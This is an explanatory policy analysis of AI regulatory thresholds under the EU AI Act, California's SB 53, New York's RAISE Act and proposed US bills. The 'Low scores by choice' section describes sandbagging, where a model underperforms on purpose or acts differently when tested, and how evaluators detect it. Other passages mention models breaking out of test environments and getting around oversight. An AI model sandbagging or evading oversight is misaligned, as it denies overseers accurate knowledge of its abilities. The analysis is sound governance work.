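Under Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical methods, including indicators and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test.

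The test is unusual among capability thresholds because it compares a model with the most advanced models instead of describing a harm the model could cause. A model could qualify by being brilliant at mathematics and translation, while one that was excellent at breaking into computers but mediocre at everything else might not. Because the most advanced models keep improving, a model that meets the definition one year can fall short two years later without having become any safer.

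The Act names no benchmark or score, although the Commission can add benchmarks without a new law. Its research centre had 15 outside experts work on the classification of these models between September 2024 and June 2025. The resulting studies include one on identifying high-impact capabilities and another on safety benchmarks. In a note to the collection's compute study, by Erben and colleagues, the editors warn that many of the problems still lack a widely accepted solution.

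#### Designation

The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those in the general test, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
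- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Only the entry on benchmarks measures ability directly. Three of the others describe what went into the model, and two concern how many customers it has. Annex XIII gives no weights, so a provider can't calculate whether its model will be designated, but the Commission can deal with cases that a single number would miss. For example, the 70-billion-parameter student model from the distillation example stayed below the compute threshold, but the Commission could designate it for high benchmark scores and a large number of business users.

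A provider can contest a designation, but only after six months and only for new, detailed and objective reasons. It can also contest the compute presumption. Test results are an obvious form of evidence in both cases, and lower scores strengthen the provider's argument.

### Tiers that providers write themselves

Once a model has systemic-risk status, the EU leaves its provider to make the first attempt at deciding how much danger is too much. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. Signatories must define *systemic risk tiers* for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These tiers are levels of danger that each provider defines for itself, unlike the Act's risk tiers, which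 are the same for everyone.

A tier under the Code must be measurable and defined by the model's capabilities, though the provider may add other measures, such as an estimate of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider must also explain why it considers the risk acceptable, leave a safety margin for errors, and withhold or restrict the model if the risk is not acceptable.

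One provider might set its hacking tiers at 20, 50 and 80 tasks solved out of 100, while a competitor might set them at 30 and 70. A model that solves 55 would be in the second of the provider's three tiers and the first of the competitor's two. The AI Office can question either scheme, but the Code has no rule for choosing between them.

Companies were writing thresholds like these before any law required them to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in every policy it studied in August 2024. Typical thresholds concern a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, to copy itself and keep running without people, or to automate AI research. Companies commit that, as a model approaches a threshold, they will protect its *weights* (the trained parameters, which a thief could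 copy) and add safeguards before deploying it.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework had two capability levels. A model was "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. High models required safeguards before release, and Critical models also required them during development.

#### When the law enforces a company's own line

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish such a framework, including its thresholds, and the state can fine a developer for breaking it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies check their claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that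 the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Even with better checking, holding companies to their own thresholds puts the more cautious ones at a disadvantage. Suppose one company promises extra protection for any model that solves 50 of the hacking tasks, and its competitor promises the same at 80. If both release a model that solves 55 without the extra protection, only the first company has broken the law. Its lawyers will probably suggest a higher threshold next time, which SB 53 allows as long as the company publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Competition can also lead companies to loosen their commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework said the company might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

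The argument for letting companies set their own thresholds is that they know most about their models, and that a number written into a statute could be out of date within months. Publishing the thresholds also lets outsiders compare and criticise them. This is a reasonable way to start while nobody knows what the right thresholds are, but it is much less convincing as a permanent arrangement, because the law only makes each company keep to the level of safety it chose. ARI (2026), a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, calls for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

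### A model that scores 46

Whoever writes the threshold, someone has to determine whether a model reaches it. For example, a model that solves 46 of the 100 hacking tasks falls below a pass mark of 50.

The 100 tasks are only a sample of all the programs that an attacker might want to break into. If the testers picked them at random, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.098

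or about 10 points. The plausible range for the model's true success rate therefore runs from 36 to 56 percent, with the pass mark well inside it. Even if the true rate is exactly 46 percent, the model has about one chance in four of reaching 50 on a fresh set of 100 tasks. To shrink the margin to four points, the testers would need about 600 tasks, and good hacking tasks take skilled people a long time to write.

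A law can decide in advance who bears this uncertainty. If it compares the score with the pass mark, it doesn't cover the model, but if it uses the upper end of the range, it covers this model and any other that solves at least 41 tasks. Using the upper end covers more harmless models, but it gives providers a reason to pay for better testing, because a model tested on 600 tasks would be covered only if it solved at least about 46 percent of them.

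Then someone gives the same model better tools, perhaps a program for inspecting other software, a place to keep notes and permission to retry after a failure. It now solves 58 of the same 100 tasks, though its parameters and training compute are unchanged. Testing it on 600 tasks with the old tools would have measured its performance with those tools more precisely, but would not have shown what it could do with better ones.

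Retries alone can greatly raise a model's chance of solving a task. If a model has a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. A tester who allows only one attempt would report 5 percent. An attacker can usually tell whether an exploit worked, so failed attempts do little to hinder them.

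The EU's Code of Practice deals with this partly by requiring tests to match the effort realistic attackers would put in, and partly through the safety margin. A provider that expects better tools to add 12 points to a model's score could act at a score of 38 instead of 50. But any margin is a forecast, because nobody knows how much next year's tools will add. A law that relied on capability thresholds would have to require new tests after release, including for models that their providers had not changed.

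Bommasani and colleagues note that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science, and say policymakers should be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as its value. For the hacking test, that would mean dropping the 100 programs once models had learned to solve them or attackers had moved on to something else.

### Low scores by choice

A provider can get a low score without falsifying anything by choosing which test results to report. If the threshold is 50 percent, a model with a true success rate of 54 percent should count as over it. But that model has about an 18 percent chance of scoring below 50 percent on any one set of 100 tasks. If the provider runs five independent sets and reports only the lowest score, the chance of reporting a score below 50 percent rises to about 64 percent. The remedy is to specify the test before anyone runs it or require the provider to report every result.

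A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A developer could train it to fail at certain tasks, or it could have learned to do worse when its input looks like a test. In either case, the model scores low but still has the ability, which someone could bring out later.

The usual safeguard is to have outside evaluators test the model. They can use private tasks, choose their own tools and decide which results to report, which prevents most selective testing. They can also look for hidden ability by training the model briefly on a few solved examples. If its score rises from 46 to 80, it probably had some of that ability already.

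An outsider who can only type questions into the public product is mostly measuring its safeguards. To measure the model's ability, evaluators need a version without safeguards and a way to train it further, which for now they mostly get only if the company agrees. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for independent evaluators, which would stop a company from suing them but would not require it to give them access. Independence also doesn't help much if a model behaves differently whenever it detects a test, since it may detect the outsider's test too. In that case, evaluators can look for inconsistent scores, such as those of a model that repairs security flaws expertly but appears unable to find any.

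### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. The company gave the model to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software.

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

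Given those findings, whether a law covers a model would depend on which threshold it uses. The hacking test above requires a model to find a flaw and then exploit it, so a model that had improved only at exploiting might not do much better. A drafter could reasonably set a separate threshold for exploiting, because attackers don't always need a new flaw. Many computers still have old flaws because nobody has installed the available fix, and hospitals are slow to update equipment they can't switch off.

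The case also shows that what a law requires once a model crosses a threshold matters as much as where the threshold is set. The same ability that helps an attacker break into a hospital's network helps the hospital's own staff find its weaknesses. A ban on every use of such a model would have kept it from defenders too. Restricting access avoids that problem, provided someone chooses the recipients well.

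*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the US policy debate after the announcement, most noticeably among Trump administration officials who had dismissed national security concerns about AI for months. The government itself soon began to act on capabilities. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on both Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Four members of Congress asked for the department's technical evaluations, its criteria and the legal authority for the decision (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

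They were asking for criteria that the department had not published. The department had evidently applied some threshold, and Fable 5 had crossed it despite its safeguards. Without the criteria, a developer could not tell whether its own next model would cross the threshold, or what it could do about that.

OpenAI had a similar experience that summer. At the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, sees this as formalising government approval of frontier model releases. The process was formally voluntary under Executive Order 14409. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the office of Sen. Gillibrand, asked the administration to work with Congress on a statutory process so that companies and their customers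 could understand the rules.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for such a process, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who tests a model and what happens before its release.

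| Bill | Sponsor | Who tests | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

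Each bill would treat the model that scores 46 differently. The MONITOR Act would keep it off the market until someone approved it, so uncertainty about the score would delay its release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government has to step in to block a release, so the same uncertainty would favour the developer, because officials would have to justify blocking a model whose measured score is below the threshold, even though its true score might be above it. Under the SAFE AI Act, the outcome would depend largely on whether the government's standards applied to the score or to the upper end of its range.

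The FRONTIER Act relies most on the companies' own thresholds. Under the July version, which Trahan has since revised, verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's framework, if properly followed, was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises this as more flexible than writing technical standards into the law. It would also go further than SB 53, since a company that set its hacking threshold at 80 would have to persuade a verifier that 80 was low enough. But the verifier would need some idea of what counts as adequate. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the July bill left the minimum requirements for frameworks, and the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest, to an official whose office it created in a single line of its definitions.

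Private verifiers might not be the quickest option either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, notes that a private verification industry would have to start from scratch. Government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to examine, but it would need enough staff. The institute warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. Placing evaluators inside every company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would require even more staff.

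The SAFE AI Act would also require testing before a company used a model internally. This would cover a period that thresholds tied to public release miss, when only the developer's staff have access to a model but it can still do damage or be stolen. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions models that had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems.

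The bill's most unusual part is a threshold on how fast capabilities grow. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model. It could also require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on how fast a model's abilities grow is harder to check than a limit on the abilities themselves, because it requires comparing two uncertain scores. Suppose last year's model solved 46 of 100 tasks, and this year's solves 58 of a new set of 100. The margin of error on that 12-point rise is about 14 points, so the two models may be equally good. A rise from 46 to 58 may also mean something quite different from a rise from 86 to 98, where the model has solved nearly every task. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier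 to check, but they would have all the weaknesses of compute as a proxy for ability.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. The delay is more than twice that long, so another jump of that size could happen before the ordinary rules applied.

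## Company size, role in the supply chain and moment of release

A company's revenue is much easier to check than what its model can do. Accountants already audit revenue, and it doesn't change when someone gives the model better tools. Some AI laws therefore base coverage on the company as well as the model. Coverage may depend on how much the company earns, what part it played in making a product, and whether it has released the product yet.

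### California's two lines

California's SB 53 sets one threshold for a model's training compute and another for its developer's revenue. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

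An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A lab with $40 million in sales is therefore large if it belongs to a retailer with $90 billion. If the retailer holds only a minority stake that gives it no control, its revenue doesn't count.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk that a single incident causes mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage), or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. Only large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments at release, and report to the state on the risks of models they use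 internally.

SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot fine it under SB 53. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue.

California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies whose models are behind the frontier. It also wrote in the statute that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

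### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different second test, a computing cost above $100 million, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that bring the act into line with California's from 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

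The definitions now match California's, including the $500 million threshold and the rule on affiliates. This helps companies that spend heavily before they earn much. A start-up that spends $150 million on a training run and takes in $20 million a year would have met the original cost test but now falls outside the heavier tier.

New York is stricter in other ways. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for each repeat violation by a large developer. A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. Large developers share the cost of the office in the state's Department of Financial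 Services that supervises them.

By August 2026 three states had enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks, as ARI (2026) counted them.

### The case for regulating the company

Financial regulation is also the main precedent for a more thorough approach. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on the most advanced AI should be triggered by facts about the developer rather than its models or their uses.

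One argument against triggers based on dangerous model properties is that nobody yet agrees on which properties are dangerous or how to measure them. On this view, an AI law's main purpose for now is to help the government and the public find out, but such a trigger requires the answer before anyone has to investigate. It also gives developers a reason not to investigate, because a company that never tests for the property never learns that the law applies to it.

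Compute avoids that problem, but they argue that it is an increasingly poor proxy, for much the same reasons other critics give. They add a case that would be very hard to handle under any counting rule. Suppose a developer uses a covered model to discover a better design, then trains a new model with that design, using too little compute to reach the threshold. Someone would have to decide whether the new model counts because a covered one helped invent its design, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work.

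They also point to risks that don't belong to any single model. A spy could steal an algorithm that the developer failed to guard, or an employee could sabotage the systems that keep its models under control. A company might also have one model that can act on its own but lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. The two might be dangerous together even if neither is especially dangerous alone.

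Ball and Ramakrishnan reject use-based triggers for frontier risks because a user can't detect or fix a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. They also argue that use-based laws can burden far more people. Under Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill they use as an example, an employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This is the weakest part of their argument because it treats an unusually broad bill as typical. Colorado's new law on automated decisions is narrower. But their proposal excludes narrow systems, such as software for processing insurance claims, so they could accept a separate law for hiring tools.

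Companies change slowly, and only five to ten in the United States build frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare these developers with banks. A pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so drug law can examine each product. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so US law regulates much of finance by regulating institutions. A widely used AI system is more like the financial product, because its safety depends on what the developer continues to do after release.

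Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

Covering the company also makes it less important to define a "new" model. SB 53 requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or offering, and before any decision likely to add major capabilities or serious risk.

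The point about risks outside any one model is convincing, but it mostly concerns what the duties should cover. A law can use a model to decide who is covered and then regulate the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this hybrid as a possible intermediate step, and SB 53, enacted less than three months after their paper, is a cautious version of it. The case for a company *trigger* therefore depends mainly on how badly compute and capability tests work.

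### Small firms, large firms and late revenue

Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek to show that small organisations can develop influential and potentially risky models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their trigger would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread well behind the frontier. They think the leading companies would still need their own rules, but admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for everyone else. A compute threshold does little to cover small companies, since those with little money usually can't buy much compute. Requiring both compute and revenue, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties, leaves out even more companies.

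The opposite error is to cover a large company whose AI is harmless. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic measures of company size because these could bring in a huge firm in another industry that is only exploring AI. Such measures could also miss Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which may be small by measures such as headcount. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger mostly avoids this by counting only spending on general-purpose AI, so a supermarket chain with 300,000 employees and a small AI team stays outside it.

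A spending threshold would cover a company that spent $1.2 billion on a model that turned out to be mediocre. How much that matters depends on the duties the law imposes. If the company has to write a report twice a year, the unnecessary burden is small, and the government learns that the model is mediocre. The burden is much larger if the company needs a licence and resident inspectors, as a nuclear plant does. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe duties across that range without choosing among them.

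Another problem with using revenue is that it can come long after a company finishes its model. Suppose a start-up spends $1.5 billion on AI research in 2026 and finishes a model above 10^26 operations that June. It has no sales until 2027, when it takes in $700 million. Under SB 53, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028, a year and a half after it finished the model, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, it would have been covered as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026.

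Spending is a better measure than revenue of who might soon have a dangerous model. California seems to have chosen revenue because it better measures who can afford a compliance department. Spending is also harder to define. Two accountants could disagree about whether to include employees' shares, or a data centre that both trains models and serves customers. That would matter for a company near a $1 billion threshold but not for one that spends $5 billion.

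### Matching the threshold to the aim

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four types and recommend starting with the one that fits the law's aim. The table gives their examples, including precedents from other fields.

| Threshold based on | Example for AI | Precedent | Fits a law that aims to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Number of employees | US workplaces with at most 10 employees are exempt from some injury records | Spare small companies |
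| Cost | Computing cost of training | US plants need permits if they can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Concentrate on models that take a lot of capital |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Lead limits for children's products | Prevent misuse of a particular ability |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU platforms with 45 million monthly users have extra duties | Watch systems that society depends on |

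By this reasoning, SB 53's revenue threshold suits its aim of sparing smaller companies, though revenue is a weak indicator of danger. Bommasani and colleagues also caution against using training compute alone. California added revenue as a second test, but only for the heavier duties.

California's legislature took up advice on keeping thresholds current. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell early and easily that they are covered, and whether outsiders can check. The legislature would have to pass any changes.

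### When a customer becomes the provider

A company's duties also depend on its role, which can change after a product has been sold. Article 25 of the EU AI Act makes a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- **Rebranding.** A staffing agency buys the hiring tool and sells it as its own product. The agency is now the provider, although it can agree by contract that the software company will carry out the duties.
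- **Substantial modification.** An employer connects the tool to a program that scores applicants' social media posts. If the software company's original assessment didn't foresee this, and the change affects whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, the employer becomes the provider. Updates that the software company planned and documented in advance don't count.
- **A new purpose.** An employer turns a general office assistant into a tool for ranking applicants, which makes it high-risk.

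The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but normally still has to help the new provider. A similar rule covers manufacturers. If a lift maker sells a lift under its own name and the lift contains another firm's high-risk door software, the lift maker is the software's provider.

These rules make sense when the new provider knows what it changed and can get the rest of the information from the old provider. They work less well for the staffing agency, which may have changed only the logo. Still, applicants and regulators will look for the company named on the product, and the agency is well placed to demand the paperwork before it signs the contract.

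The provider of the general-purpose model inside the tool can change too. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the software company becomes the model's provider if the AI firm clearly and unequivocally excludes the EU market and the software company sells a product containing the model there anyway. The software company would then have to document the model's training, even though it has never had access to the model's internals.

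### One third of the original compute

Many companies further train other companies' general-purpose models. The EU AI Act doesn't specify when this makes them providers of a new model, so the European Commission set a test in its guidelines. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

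Take the model with 70 billion parameters and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. If the software company trains the model further on a billion tokens of CVs and job descriptions, it uses

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

or less than a hundredth of one percent of the original. To cross the line it would need 5 trillion tokens, and about five days on 10,000 H100 chips running at half their top speed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly expects most fine-tuning to stay below the line.

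A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original total must instead use a third of the legal threshold for that kind of model, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the model has systemic-risk status and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. The 70-billion-parameter model doesn't, so the software company would reach this lower threshold with about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Modifiers therefore have a strong reason to ask for the real figure, and two companies making the same change could have different duties because only one obtained it.

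A company that modifies an ordinary model enough to meet the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data. If the original model has systemic-risk status, the new one is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

The Commission chose a relative test because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a larger model, so an absolute limit would have been stricter for large models. But compute is a poor measure of how a modification affects safety. Suppose someone trains the 405-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of examples of answering dangerous requests, and it stops refusing them. This takes 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the original total. The modification may have changed the risk significantly, which is the Commission's underlying test, but the compute indicator would not show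 it. A regulator who wanted to treat this person as a provider would have to rely on the general wording.

California seems to treat modifiers differently from the EU. It counts both original training and later fine-tuning towards a model's total compute, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the 10^26 threshold. Suppose a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations modifying another firm's model, which was trained with 2 × 10^26. That is 35 percent of the original compute, so the company becomes a provider in the EU. It probably isn't a frontier developer in California, because it has used less than 10^26 operations itself.

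### Who is exempt

The EU exempts some *open-source* models, which anyone can download and change, from part of the rules. Their providers don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU don't need a representative there. All of them must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because releasing a model's parameters reveals little about its data. Models with systemic-risk status get no exemption.

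Many models that their makers call open don't qualify. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the parameters, architecture and usage information must be public. Licences that allow only research don't qualify, nor do those that require companies to get separate permission once they have a certain number of users. The European Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights.

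The provider also can't charge for the model, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. A model isn't free if people can use it only on the provider's website and that site carries paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access also counts as charging, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. The provider may still sell optional support.

The hiring tool would stay in the high-risk tier even if its code were published, because the Act's separate exception for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no open-source exemption. Both define deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, as an open release does.

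*Research* exemptions usually depend on who is doing the work or how far it has gone. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research, along with Empire AI, a research consortium. California's SB 53 has no research exemption. A private university with a hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year, so one that trained a model above 10^26 operations in California could be a large frontier developer, though few universities could afford the training run.

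For *small firms*, the EU mostly reduces the burden instead of removing it. A hiring tool is high-risk whether the company selling it has five employees or 5,000, because an unfair ranking harms an applicant just as much in either case. But the smaller company can use a simplified form for its technical documentation, and its maximum fine is lower. The fine for breaking the high-risk rules is usually capped at €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. For firms with fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in turnover, the cap is whichever is lower, so a firm with €4 million in turnover can be fined at most €120,000.

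### A model that only staff use

A law triggered by release doesn't cover the period when only the developer's staff use a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example in which staff use a model to build new models or monitor the company's security, and the model has aims its developer didn't intend.

The EU's rules for *systems* avoid this gap by also covering a system that a company puts into service for its own use, such as a hiring tool an employer built for itself. For general-purpose *models*, though, a provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Offering access through a website, an app or a download counts as supplying it.

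The European Commission also treats a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Using the model to rank job applicants for the developer's Dublin office would meet the second condition. Using it to write code for the developer's public chatbot might meet the first, but the developer could argue that its engineers would have managed without the model. Pure research experiments would probably meet neither condition.

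If the developer plans to sell the model in the EU, the rules apply much earlier. The duty to notify the Commission can arise before training begins. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks during the model's lifecycle, which the Commission treats as starting with the main training run. The rules therefore cover internal use before a planned release.

As a result, a developer that intends to release a model has to manage its risks from the start, while one that always meant to keep its model for its own research may have no duties under this part of the Act, even if that model is more dangerous.

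Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, whether or not it releases the model. A large frontier developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can choose the other schedule and tell the state in writing, while in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

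Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and only its own staff have access to it. The table assumes that the RAISE Act's amendments are in force and that some of the work takes place in each state.

| Situation | EU AI Act | California and New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large developer uses it only for research and will never sell it | Probably outside | Framework, internal-risk summaries and incident reports |
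| The same, but it plans an EU release in six months | Notice, risk assessment and security from training onwards | The same duties, plus a public report at release |
| A large developer uses it to rank applicants in Dublin | Counts as placed on the market | Framework, internal-risk summaries and incident reports |
| A start-up without revenue uses it only for research | Probably outside | Incident reports, but no framework or internal-risk summaries |

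Location matters more in New York, where the RAISE Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. If a company's researchers and computers are all in California, the act doesn't apply until someone deploys or operates the model in New York. One team using it from a Manhattan office would probably be enough for the act to apply.

Even where the two state laws apply, they don't require anyone's approval before staff start using a model. Under the quarterly schedule, California could learn of a worrying assessment almost three months after the company wrote it. The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would require tests before internal use. The start-up in the last row would not have to send an assessment, although its model might be as capable as the large developer's.

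## Categories used in government purchasing

A government can also set conditions on the AI it buys. A federal agency that wants the hiring tool can ask for test results before it signs, forbid the software company from training other products on the agency's data, and cancel if the tool performs badly. It doesn't need a general AI statute for this, because the company accepts the terms in a contract. Private buyers can be affected too, since many suppliers would rather sell one product that meets the government's terms than maintain two.

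Rules based on government purchasing don't cover products that no agency buys, and they are easy to reverse. In March 2024, the US government set its main *procurement classes*, which are categories of AI that it treats differently when buying or using them. A new administration replaced them a year later.

### From two federal classes to one

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, created the first classes in the memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). AI was *rights-impacting* if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to government services. The hiring tool would have been in this class. AI was *safety-impacting* if it could significantly affect things such as human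 life, the environment or critical infrastructure, and some systems were in both classes.

The replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), merges the two classes into one, called *high-impact* AI. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six areas, including civil rights, access to employment or credit, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. The new class therefore covers most of what the two old ones did.

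The duties changed more. M-24-10 required agencies to notify people negatively affected by a rights-impacting system, and in many cases to let them opt out in favour of a human. M-25-21 keeps a right to human review and appeal, where appropriate, but has no general duty to notify, so people may not know they have anything to appeal.

### What counts as "a principal basis"

Neither memo defines "a principal basis." The article "a" suggests that a decision can have several principal bases, which would make the test broader than New York City's. An employer there can avoid coverage by regrouping its other criteria until one outweighs the AI score. A federal agency that did the same would still have trouble explaining why a score worth 30 percent of the total was not a principal basis, though it would have a good argument at 5 percent. Between those figures, the agency has to use its judgment.

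AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. For example, an AI's ranking of applicants is plainly a principal basis for rejecting those whose files nobody opened, even if a person signs each rejection letter.

The memo also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. One covers decisions about federal employment, including "preemployment screening", which describes the hiring tool. Others cover medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country, fraud detection in benefits, and robots that could seriously injure someone. A few go beyond the EU's high-risk list, such as machine translation that directly informs an agency decision.

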